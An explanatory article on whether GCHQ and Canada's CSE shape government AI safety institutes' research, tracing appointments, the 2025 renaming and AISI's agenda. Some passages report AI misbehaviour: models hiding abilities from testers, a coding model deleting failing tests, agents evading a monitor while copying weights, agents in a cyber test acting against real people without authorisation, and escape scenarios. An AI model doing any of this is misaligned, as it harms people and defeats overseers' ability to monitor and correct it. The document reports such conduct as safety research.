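# Critiques of signals intelligence agencies' influence on government AI safety research

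## The agencies, the AI institutes and how they are connected

Since 2023 several governments have set up public institutes to study the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems available. Britain founded the first, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and Canada opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute a year later. Both are civilian bodies, but some of what they study, especially cyber attacks, is also the work of signals intelligence agencies, which intercept communications and usually protect their own country's networks as well. Britain's agency is GCHQ, and Canada's is the Communications Security Establishment (CSE). Critics argue that such agencies have too much influence over what the institutes research and how much of it they publish. Defenders reply that nobody can test a frontier model properly without the agencies. The merits of each position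 depend a good deal on the actual ties between the agencies and the institutes, which are fairly well documented publicly in Britain but not in Canada.

### Two agencies that spy and protect

Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) grew out of a codebreaking school that the British government founded in 1919 and that was based at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. GCHQ gathers intelligence by intercepting phone, radio and internet traffic and by hacking into foreign computer systems. It also advises government and industry on how to protect their own systems. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2016, does most of this protective work. Britons who have heard of the NCSC know it for its advice on passwords and its help after large cyber attacks. It has its own name and chief executive but is part of GCHQ, which answers to the Foreign Secretary.

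CSE does much the same for Canada. Under an act in force since 2019, it collects foreign signals intelligence, protects federal and other important networks, runs cyber operations against foreign targets, and gives technical help to the police, the military and other security bodies. It answers to the Minister of National Defence. CSE, too, has a public-facing defensive arm, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre), which opened in 2018. CSE began in 1946 as a branch of the National Research Council, the federal science body that now runs one of the Canadian institute's two research streams. It left the council in 1975, and this history is not evidence that the two work together today.

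Each agency therefore looks for weaknesses both in other people's systems, to exploit them, and in its own country's systems, to fix them.

Much of what these agencies know is secret, and the terms "classification" and "clearance" are central to the dispute. Classification is a legal marking that restricts information to people with permission to see it. A GCHQ list of unrepaired flaws in a foreign telephone network, for example, would be classified, and an official who passed it to a university could go to prison. Clearance is the vetting that gives a person this permission. A biologist who joins AISI to test whether a model gives dangerous advice about viruses may have to let officials look into her finances, past and foreign contacts before she can read what the government knows about weapons programmes.

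### AISI and its place in government

AISI began as a taskforce, which the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023 and which started with £100 million. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described itself as a start-up inside government. It was formally part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a civilian ministry, and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to both the Technology Secretary and the Prime Minister. In June 2023 the department employed only one frontier AI researcher, a doctoral student who had paused his degree. Eleven weeks later the team had, by its own count, more than fifty years of combined experience in frontier AI.

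In November 2023 the government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, a name it kept until February 2025. The founding plan, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three jobs: running evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold), doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The plan ruled out the institute acting as a regulator, certifying any system as safe, or taking responsibility for decisions to release one.

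The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Access was planned around promises that leading AI companies had made to the taskforce, and three years later it still depended on the companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that this goodwill failed AISI for 17 days in autumn 2026, after the White House asked American companies to hold new models back. AISI has not publicly campaigned for more power. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it wrote that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

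AISI cannot compel companies to work with it, so it has to offer them something. DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge. If that is right, and the intelligence agencies hold much of that knowledge, then AISI's ties to them are plausibly one reason companies are willing to deal with it. This is an inference, since no company has published its reasons in those terms, but it would help explain why ministers of both main parties have maintained the ties.

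The AI Security Institute is well funded by British standards. In mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than a hundred technical staff.

Its parent department has changed. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and shared out its work. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. Two days later the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* gave a more exact address, the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that joins 10 Downing Street to the core of the Cabinet Office. The same unit contains an "AI Taskforce", which is easy to confuse with the body of 2023. It is a new group under the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, with a remit for growth and public services. (AISI's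 own web pages still carried DSIT's name at the end of November.)

AISI remains a civilian body under a civilian minister, and GCHQ is not in its chain of command. But the move put it in the Cabinet Office, which has long housed the staff who coordinate national security policy and whose associated bodies include the government's vetting service. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reported that AI adoption had gone to the business department, and the government's AI incubator and the oversight of online safety to the culture department. Ball worried that nobody would be in control of AI policy as a whole.

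### The dangers in dispute

Much of the argument over intelligence agencies' influence is about which dangers get staff and money. DSIT's 2023 plan listed four areas for early testing: abilities that help attackers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control.

Misuse is harm that a person causes with an AI system, such as when a criminal gets a model to write code for breaking into a hospital's network. AISI says it studies how much AI systems can assist with cyber attacks, and it also tests whether they can help with biological and chemical weapons.

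Societal harms are spread across a population and often have no attacker. If many employers use the same model to sort job applications, and the model marks down people with foreign-sounding names, thousands of people lose interviews even though nobody broke into the system or intended the harm. The 2023 plan listed biased outputs, discrimination, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions as societal harms.

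Alignment is research on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. For example, a programmer might ask a coding model to make a failing program pass its tests, and the model might delete the tests. Nobody intended harm, but the system's own behaviour is at fault, and alignment researchers try to train models that do not behave this way. If such faults persist in much more capable systems, people fear a loss of control, in which an AI acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop, for example by copying itself to outside computers before they can shut it down.

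These categories overlap. A model that hides its abilities from testers, for example, is an alignment problem and also makes misuse harder to measure. Still, a signals agency has an obvious professional interest in cyber attacks and much less in job applications, and critics' suspicion starts from that difference.

### GCHQ's ties to AISI

The oldest tie dates from September 2023, when the Frontier AI Taskforce named Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, to its seven-member advisory board. Two other members came from the national security side of government. They were Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser, and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Security officials therefore held three of the seven seats, but only one of them came from a signals agency. The remaining members were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who was among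 the best-known alignment researchers, the doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard, and the vice-chair, Matt Clifford, who helped to organise the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. The taskforce publicly explained that it included security officials because several of the risks touched on national security.

The board carried over to the new institute, and in 2024 the AI Security Institute still listed Keast-Butler and Collins as members. Its mid-2026 profile mentioned national security leaders on the board but named only Bengio, so it is unclear whether GCHQ still has its seat. A seat on an advisory board lets an agency give its views and learn of plans early, but it carries no authority over the budget or the research programme, at least formally.

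AISI's directorship is the tie that has drawn the most comment. Its founding director was Ollie Ilott, a civil servant who had run the domestic side of the Prime Minister's private office. In August 2025 he became interim director general for AI at DSIT, and that autumn Adam Beaumont, who had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced him at AISI as interim director. According to his official UK government biography, *Adam Beaumont*, he had also led an AI research laboratory and handled crises during major terrorist incidents.

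Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, broke the story in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, and AISI confirmed the appointment only after Transformer had asked about it. Transformer judged that the choice seemed to cement the institute's focus on national security and would probably strengthen its partnerships with the intelligence agencies. *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* (Hersey, 2025) went further and interpreted the appointment as a step towards security and defence and away from safety. Both were forecasts made within weeks of the new director's arrival. Ilott's new post included responsibility for AISI, according to the UK government's *Ollie Ilott*, so a civilian official still oversaw the interim director from GCHQ, which counts somewhat against Hersey's stronger reading.

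Beaumont stayed for less than a year. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that he was returning to a previous position at GCHQ and that Henry de Zoete had become director. Critics can fairly point out that a director who expects to return to an agency has a reason to keep on good terms with it. This justifies looking closely at what AISI did during his tenure, but it does not show that any particular decision was skewed.

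De Zoete, who was in post by September 2026, came from politics and technology. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, he was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until July 2024 and led the creation of the institute he now runs. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. The UK government's *Nate Burnikell* shows that he had worked on the project since the taskforce, where he was head of safety, and had since led AISI's research and evaluation teams, although UKTN presented him as a newcomer from DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, the chief technology officer, would give up that full-time job at the end of September.

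On 30 November AISI published de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, and introduced the two men as its "Directors". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. That concern is much closer to alignment than to cyber crime. But AISI expressed it three months after the GCHQ official had left, so it does not show what the institute's priorities were while he was there.

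Day-to-day work with the NCSC is harder to see from outside. In a letter to a parliamentary committee in February 2025, Kyle (2025), then the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, wrote that AISI worked with the national security community and built on the expertise of the NCSC, which he called the national technical authority for cyber security. He did not say how many staff were involved, list any projects or explain who decides what the two bodies do together. He also named partners that are not signals agencies, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, which helps AISI assess what models can do in sciences with military uses. Advice on chemical weapons from defence scientists raises questions about secrecy, but it does not come from an agency with a dual mission, so critics should not count it as "GCHQ influence",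 as they sometimes do.

In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a more specific joint project, in which the NCSC and AISI were looking at how the country should respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. Such an incident could be an attack by a person using agents. It could also involve an agent that has slipped its operators' control, which takes the NCSC some way beyond ordinary cyber crime.

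### The Canadian institute

Canada's institute is smaller and more loosely organized. The government created it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, roughly a tenth of AISI's annual budget. The institute is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry ministry, according to the department's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the responsible minister. A small office there handles policy and international work, and the research is done elsewhere, in two streams.

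The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, runs one of them, paying Canadian and foreign academics for AI safety projects that they propose themselves. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) put the government's contribution to CIFAR at C$27 million. That appears to come out of the C$50 million, in which case investigator-led work has more than half the money. A research council guides the programme, with members from CIFAR, the National Research Council and the country's three national AI institutes. Ten grants in June 2025 went to subjects such as misinformation and models that fit human values. Two larger projects followed in November, one on fake evidence in the courts and one on AI systems that handle minority dialects badly.

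The government chooses the projects in the other stream, and the National Research Council carries them out. Critics focus on this stream because Brooks described its purpose as work on "government priorities like cybersecurity and national security", which is CSE's field. The projects the government has named look milder than that phrase suggests. According to the ministerial briefing, there were thirteen, including projects on deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks for testing models. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's description of its own work includes joint testing with other countries' institutes and guidance for developers and the public.

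Neither the launch announcement nor the ministerial briefing mentions a formal role for CSE, whether as a funder, a partner or a member of the research council. This does not prove that CSE has no part. Two public documents can easily omit an informal arrangement or a cleared official who reads drafts, and it would be strange if a federal programme on cybersecurity never consulted the Cyber Centre. But the claim that CSE steers the Canadian institute currently rests on the institute's subject matter, whereas in the British case there are named people and dates.

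The closest thing on record to an intelligence channel is a recent arrangement between the British and Canadian governments. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published in October, the two countries recommitted their AI institutes to working together and agreed to share more information on AI security, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and GCHQ and CSE are its British and Canadian signals intelligence members. CSE seems likely to handle some of that reporting, though the announcement does not mention the agency. The two countries also cooperate openly, including through a C$1 million agreement in July 2025 to fund alignment research.

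### The criticisms and the defence

Critics of these arrangements make four claims:

- Ties to signals agencies pull public research towards misuse, and cyber attack in particular, at the expense of alignment.
- The same ties help to push societal harms such as discrimination out of the institutes' work.
- Classification and clearances bring secrecy into research that the public pays for and that outside scientists need to be able to check.
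- An agency with a dual mission may want some weaknesses in AI systems to stay unrepaired, which makes it a doubtful partner for a body that exists to find and report them.

The main defence of the agencies' involvement is that some of the most dangerous things a frontier model might do can be judged only with knowledge the state keeps secret, so testers without intelligence expertise and clearances would be guessing.

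## What it means for an intelligence agency to influence a research agenda

In their claims about alignment and societal harms, critics hold that a signals agency has caused the institutes to study different things than they otherwise would. Board seats, shared projects and staff members' former employers are relevant evidence but cannot establish this on their own, because an agency can be closely involved with an institute without changing what it studies.

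An intelligence agency influences a research agenda if the agenda would have been different had the agency wanted something else or stayed away. "Agenda" here means the questions that get staff, computing time and money. Suppose AISI moves five researchers from studying how chatbots affect voters to studying attacks on power stations, and GCHQ officials welcome the move. GCHQ had no influence on it if AISI would have moved them anyway because models had become much better at such attacks, but it did if AISI moved them because GCHQ's director asked, even if the move was wise.

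Influence in this sense can be harmless or useful. If the NCSC shows AISI good evidence that criminals are using a model to break into hospital computer systems, and AISI then tests models for that capability, few critics would object. Critics object when the agenda follows the agency's interests even though the evidence supports different priorities.

Influence can also keep a research agenda as it is. A team might drop a proposal because it expects GCHQ to dislike it, even though nobody has asked it to, and leave no record of the decision. So a lack of public evidence does not completely rule out influence. But critics cannot treat that lack as proof, because then no evidence could count against their claim.

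### Five channels

An intelligence agency can influence a research agenda in five main ways: through staff, money, tasking, the supply of secret information, and control over where and how tests run.

Staffing is the most visible channel of influence. People who have spent a career in intelligence bring its habits and contacts, and some expect to go back. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described AISI's roughly 100 employees as coming from British intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies. This confirms that the channel exists but not how large it is, because the article gave no breakdown and "intelligence agencies" could include MI5 and MI6 as well as GCHQ.

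Funding is harder to link to GCHQ, since there is no public sign that the agency pays for any of AISI's work, but shared budgets could still influence research. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget provided another £500 million for purposes including testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement did not give the amount for each purpose. If testing and cyber defence compete for the same money, officials may favour tests that serve both.

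Tasking means asking an institute to do a particular piece of work. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of its posts, includes a September 2025 project with the NCSC on whether the system used in cyber security for reporting software flaws could work for AI safeguards. In spring 2026 the two bodies shared work on how defenders can use advanced models. The list does not show who proposed these joint projects.

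An agency that supplies secret information can shape research without asking for anything. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) describes how AISI works with the NCSC, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) and other partners to identify ways AI could cause serious harm through cyber attack. AISI then works out what a model would need to be able to do in each scenario and builds tests for those abilities, so whoever supplies the scenarios influences what it measures. AISI counts the ability to bring national security information into tests as an advantage state evaluators have over others. The risk is that this information comes mostly from the security side. The NCSC can describe attacks that no university knows about, but no comparable agency holds secret information about unfair hiring software.

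An agency can influence research by controlling where and how tests run, including the premises, the computers, who may watch and who may read the results. The Star reported that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Those recipients can respond to findings that other scientists never see. Others besides British intelligence can use this channel, as the White House did in autumn 2026 when it had American companies withhold new models from AISI.

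### What a claim of influence has to show

A claim that a signals agency has influenced an institute's agenda needs four things:

1. a channel that was working at the time;
2. a preference that the agency actually holds;
3. a change in the agenda, or a blocked change, that fits the preference;
4. reasons to prefer this explanation to its rivals.

Most published criticism concentrates on the channel of influence, but the agency's preference deserves more attention. GCHQ's interest in cyber attack is public. *Our First Year*, AISI's November 2024 review by Ilott and Leung, quoted a warning from the country's cyber agency that AI would almost certainly make cyber attacks more numerous and more damaging within two years. The Straits Times reported that by November 2026 the NCSC was advising Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within the next two years. But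 wanting more work on cyber attack is different from wanting less on alignment or discrimination, and GCHQ has not publicly said it wants less on either.

Critics can answer that displacement requires no such wish, because with a fixed number of staff, every researcher hired for cyber work is one fewer for everything else. That reasoning is sound, but AISI's staff has grown. By the institute's own account, it had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, and its technical staff had passed a hundred by mid-2026. Cyber work could have grown substantially without any other team shrinking. To show displacement, a critic would need to point to a team that shrank or a proposal that lost out to cyber work.

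One of four rival explanations for a change in a research agenda is that ministers decided on it. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham had AISI publish its letter on the risk of losing control of AI and announced that it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. A prime minister can thus quickly redirect part of the institute's work.

American politics is another. AISI depends on American companies for most of the models it tests, and British ministers want good relations with Washington for many reasons unrelated to AI.

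The companies also have their own priorities. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, traced its origins to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An institute that relies on such companies for access has reason to study risks they recognise.

The last alternative explanation for the shift towards cyber is that the threat itself grew. The AI Security Institute found that the best models of 2023 could do cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and that by 2025 models were starting to complete tasks that usually require ten years or more. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Any competent testing body would have moved people to cyber work in response to figures like these.

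These explanations lead to different predictions. If the threat explains the growth in cyber work, that work should also grow at institutes with no links to a signals agency. Work on loss of control should grow too, because models have also become better at acting alone. In AISI's tests, their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% two years later. If ministers are responsible, changes in the research agenda should cluster around speeches, budgets and changes of government. GCHQ's influence would be the better explanation if cyber work grew faster than the threat seemed to justify, especially after people from GCHQ gained authority.

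A minister's choices cannot always be cleanly separated from GCHQ's preferences, because GCHQ briefs ministers in private. A single decision can be both what the minister chose and what GCHQ wanted. Telling the two apart would require seeing the advice the minister received, which governments rarely release.

### What securitisation theory adds

Some people object to the language of security itself, no matter who chose it. The best-known account of how such language works is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. They treated security as something people do by speaking. Someone with enough standing declares that a thing people value, such as the state or a nation's identity, faces a threat to its existence, and asks for measures outside the normal rules. They called this attempt a "securitising move".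 The speaker has "securitised" the issue only if the audience that matters accepts it.

An environment ministry would normally respond to a polluted river by holding hearings, publishing measurements and arguing with the factory. If a president persuades the public that the pollution is a foreign attack on the nation's water, soldiers may take over the site and the measurements may become secret. This changes who may speak about the pollution and which rules officials may set aside, even though the chemistry is the same. For this reason, the three authors generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics where possible.

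The theory explains how AISI's new name could matter even if every project stayed the same. Once an institute is about security, a cleared official can seem like a natural expert on its work, while a sociologist of hiring seems like an outsider. Critics can also use the theory to look for exceptional measures, but there is little evidence of these in Britain. AISI gained no new legal powers when it changed its name, and it was already withholding sensitive test results before then, as Ilott and Leung acknowledged in 2024.

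Securitisation theory cannot show that a threat is exaggerated, because Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set aside whether threats are real in order to study how people come to treat them as threats. AI-assisted cyber attack could be securitised and still be as dangerous as the NCSC believes. The theory also does not imply that a signals agency caused the change, since ministers and company heads can make securitising moves too. Researchers who warn that AI could escape human control use the language of existential threat more freely than GCHQ does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote of an "increasingly securitized" AI landscape in the loose sense of a field full of security worries, so their article is not evidence of the process described in the 1998 book.

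### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle announced the name change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the trade body ADS's copy of the government announcement, the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

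The people in charge disagreed about whether anything had changed. Kyle promised in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security". Ten days later, Kyle said in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the name better fitted the priorities the team had "always focussed on". But at the end of that year, Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that AISI had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name". If Kyle and Hogarth were right, there was no change for GCHQ to have caused.

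The earlier documents show that the truth is somewhere in between. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute described its first major project as the "sociotechnical evaluation" of frontier systems, which means studying a technology together with the people and institutions that use it. By November 2024 its tests covered cyber attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and impacts on society. Security was therefore prominent well before the renaming, and Hogarth's statement is a fair description of much of the institute's work, though too strong as a description of all of it.

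The AI Security Institute's agenda of May 2025 covered more than security, which counts against the view that the institute had simply retreated into it. The agenda listed six kinds of risk. Criminal misuse had been added, as announced, but so had "societal resilience", which AISI marked as new for 2025 and which covers job disruption and overreliance on AI. The agenda also included research on whether models can hide their abilities from testers or escape human control. Kyle's written statement had allowed for this research, since it cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report that danger might come from the models themselves.

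A channel to GCHQ existed in early 2025, through the advisory board and the NCSC, but the changes fit GCHQ's known preference poorly. The new team worked with the Home Office on fraud and images of child abuse, which are mainly police matters. Dropping bias and free speech as topics did not give GCHQ anything it is known to have wanted.

Rival explanations for the renaming are stronger. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, one of the more hostile reactions at the time, connected the renaming with economic growth and with Britain's refusal, days earlier, to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris. It interpreted the renaming and the refusal as signs that Britain would follow the United States towards lighter regulation, and it did not mention GCHQ. Its claim that the institute would drop its focus on "the risks of AI" was exaggerated, as the May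 agenda shows. Kyle said the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". On the same day he announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, which suggests that his message was meant for companies as well as voters.

The renaming looks like a minister's decision, made for reasons of growth and diplomacy. GCHQ's part in it is unproven. Evidence that GCHQ advised Kyle before February 2025 to narrow the remit would change that judgement.

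### A director from GCHQ

Beaumont's time at AISI, from autumn 2025 to August 2026, is closer to an experiment. Transformer and Hersey had both predicted more emphasis on national security. If GCHQ influences AISI mainly through staff, AISI's published priorities should have shifted toward national security while he was there.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) research agenda dates from May 2025, and its website still carried the same text in August 2026. In mid-2026, AISI's profile of itself listed cyber misuse as one of seven example research areas. The others included alignment, autonomy, human influence, societal resilience and control, which means overseeing AI systems that may not behave as intended.

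Beaumont's public remarks do not fit the prediction especially well either. His review of 2025 covered tests for models that play down their abilities, a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, and a partnership with Google DeepMind on alignment-related questions. In May 2026 he told reporters that a major fear was AI's mimicry of human behaviour. The review also described exercises and briefings with national security partners, so the channel was in use, and AISI published a good deal of cyber research that year. But AISI was also funding 60 alignment projects through a grant programme whose total funding had reached £27 million by February 2026.

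There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. First, much of what AISI published under Beaumont began under Ilott, and a director's preferences might appear in print only a year later, when someone else has the job. Second, AISI acknowledges that its published agenda leaves out some methods and objectives as too sensitive, so Beaumont could have changed the private part without any outsider noticing.

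His departure is even harder to interpret because too much else had changed by the time de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to the Prime Minister three months later, in a letter that might suggest alignment became more prominent once the man from GCHQ had left. AISI had lost its parent department, and Leung had given up her full-time post for personal reasons. Ilott had gone to lead the government's new AI Taskforce, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August.

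AISI had also been alarmed by one of its own routine cyber tests, in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It spent part of the autumn investigating why. That incident and the speed at which companies were using AI to build their next models would probably have led any director to put loss of control at the top of their letter.

The published record shows no change in AISI's priorities after Beaumont's senior appointment from GCHQ. This is moderate evidence against the claim that his appointment redirected the institute, but it has little bearing on whether scenarios and secret information might influence the institute more slowly.

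### Canada

The Canadian case fails the test at a much earlier step. *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports that the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, had raised the idea of an institute a year before the launch, at the Bletchley Park summit. A senior official told Hemmadi at the launch that the government was still working out which risks the institute would check for. CSE may have offered advice at that stage, but neither the minister nor the National Research Council is part of CSE. Cybersecurity was in the plan from the first day, so there is no earlier agenda to compare it with.

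Other people wanted security on the list anyway. Melika Carroll of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Hemmadi that start-ups would be more willing to have their products tested if the tests dealt with customers' concerns, such as privacy, security and bias. CIFAR, which runs the other research stream, planned to start with bias and disinformation. Its AI strategy director, Elissa Strome, added that it could not ignore existential risks.

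Canada's federal government published a national AI strategy in June 2026. The Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* (2026) questioned four experts on the premise that the strategy did not address security or military matters. Balkan Devlen, of the Montreal Institute for Global Security, called the strategy a competent document about a narrow problem. He wanted the government to name loss of control, extreme concentration of power, war between great powers and catastrophic misuse as Canadian security interests, with a mandate and a budget to address them. Treating AI as a security matter in this way would bring loss of control into government policy, whereas British critics fear that the same label will push it out.

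The national AI strategy contains nothing on security, which would be odd if CSE strongly influenced federal AI policy. This counts only somewhat against the idea that CSE steers the Canadian institute, because the strategy was mostly about adopting AI and building computing capacity, and the government may be saving security for a separate national security strategy, which Devlen described as long awaited. An intelligence agency might also be content to stay out of a public document.

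None of the four experts criticised CSE. One of them, Dave McMahon, once held leadership positions there, and he and his co-author Jennifer Irish wanted Canada to use AI more against cyber threats. No published critique appears to address CSE's influence on Canadian AI safety research.

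## Misuse, cyber attack and alignment in the research agenda

The claim that signals agencies pull public research away from alignment rests on four premises:

1. An institute such as AISI has limited staff, money and time with new models.
2. Security agencies favour problems that have an adversary, such as a criminal or a hostile state.
3. When these agencies become involved in an institute, its effort moves towards such problems.
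4. Alignment loses out, because there the danger may come from the AI system itself.

If all four hold, AISI could become expert in how criminals might use models but learn little about what models might do on their own.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, raised this worry in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published on the day AISI changed its name. The Center argued that in ordinary English "safety" covers harm in general, including harm from a faulty machine, while "security" usually implies an attacker. It expected AISI to limit itself to harms with a clear perpetrator, and compared this to ignoring an aeroplane's safety and worrying only about who the pilot is.

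The comparison is a good one, because a plane can lose a wing even with an honest pilot, and a model that only well-meaning people use could still cause a disaster if it malfunctioned while running an electricity grid. But the Center attributed the change to governments seeing AI as a form of national power and to "AI safety" becoming associated with partisan quarrels over emotional harm. It did not mention GCHQ or any other intelligence agency. Critics who blame the agencies therefore need separate evidence of what the agencies prefer and what effect their involvement has.

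The premise that resources are limited holds over months, but less clearly over years, because AISI has grown. Time is harder to increase. AISI describes its pre-release testing as "time-bound", and teams that want to study the same new model in those weeks presumably compete for time with it. Emergencies also take people away from other work. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), several teams had to work on security after agents in a cyber test acted against real people that summer.

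### The agenda, area by area

AISI's research agenda of May 2025 divides its work into risks and solutions. Three of the six risk areas concern people who misuse AI.

The AI Security Institute had built more than 80 automated tests for cyber misuse by the time it published the agenda. It also asks specialists in hacking and AI to question models by hand, because automated tests often miss what a skilled attacker could get out of a model. The agenda gives no details about dual-use science, the area that includes chemistry and biology.

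To test for criminal misuse, AISI and other parts of government wrote requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling from a company without its auditors noticing. They reworded the requests many times, put them to several models, and had another model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. AISI acknowledged that the tests covered only text and single exchanges, and measured only whether models complied.

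The autonomous systems team studies whether a model could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. It borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, including fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a disaster and work backwards to the failures that would have to coincide. The team tests models for the separate abilities that a loss of control would require. Its benchmark for self-replication has 50 tasks. In one test, a model has to do a legitimate job while copying out another model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, without a monitoring model detecting it.

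The two remaining risk areas are human influence, which covers persuasion and emotional attachment to chatbots, and societal resilience. Societal resilience covers much of what the Center for AI Policy feared AISI would drop. It includes harms that can occur without a perpetrator, such as danger to essential infrastructure from AI built into core systems and danger to health from unreliable answers.

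The safeguards team tries to break the protections developers put on their models and helps improve those protections. The control team assumes that alignment might fail. It builds imitations of AI companies' computer systems, gives a model both a legitimate task and a harmful one, and tests whether monitoring catches the harmful one.

Alignment research in the narrow sense tries to produce models that do not attempt harm. AISI started with honesty, because a dishonest system could hide everything else researchers need to know. Its main tool is what AISI calls an asymptotic guarantee. Researchers try to prove that a model is honest if its training has converged, meaning that it has settled on a stable result. The proof does not show that real training converges, so they need further theory and experiments to establish that.

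One training method AISI wants to analyse in this way is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. The hope is that people can judge debates about questions too hard for them to answer directly. A known obstacle is the "obfuscated argument", which a dishonest debater can produce in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. An honest opponent may need exponential time to refute it, which soon becomes impossible. AISI hopes to overcome this obstacle, though possibly only under strict assumptions about how stable the arguments are.

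As written, AISI's research agenda is broad. It names the NCSC as a partner in cyber misuse and safeguards, and unspecified national security partners in criminal misuse. It names no government partner for alignment. AISI also states that its list of risks may change as it gathers views from governments, society and "national security", so security officials have an acknowledged but not exclusive say in the list.

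The agenda also gives some reason to think that security agencies' interests extend beyond human adversaries. Control research treats the model as a possible adversary, much like an employee who might be working for someone else, and intelligence agencies have long been concerned with protecting secrets from disloyal insiders. AISI expects to draw on traditional security methods for this work. An NCSC official could easily see the point of control research but would have less professional reason to care about a proof about honest debate. If signals agencies do skew AISI's agenda, theoretical alignment seems more likely to suffer than research on loss of control as a whole.

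The agenda gives no staff numbers or budgets by area, so its list of topics does not show how much effort each one gets. Team sizes may differ widely, for example from two people to thirty.

### What AISI publishes

AISI's blog offers a rough check. The AI Security Institute listed 97 posts up to 26 October 2026, 25 from before the renaming of 14 February 2025 and 72 from after it. Their titles and summaries suggest this division by main subject:

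| Main subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cyber attack and defence | 1 | 9 |
| Other misuse, including safeguards | 1 | 11 |
| Alignment, autonomy and control | 1 | 18 |
| Influence on people and effects on society | 2 | 8 |
| Methods, tools, partnerships and general news | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

After the renaming, AISI published twice as many posts on how AI systems behave as on cyber attack and defence. This is evidence against the view that alignment and related topics had been sidelined, at least in its published work.

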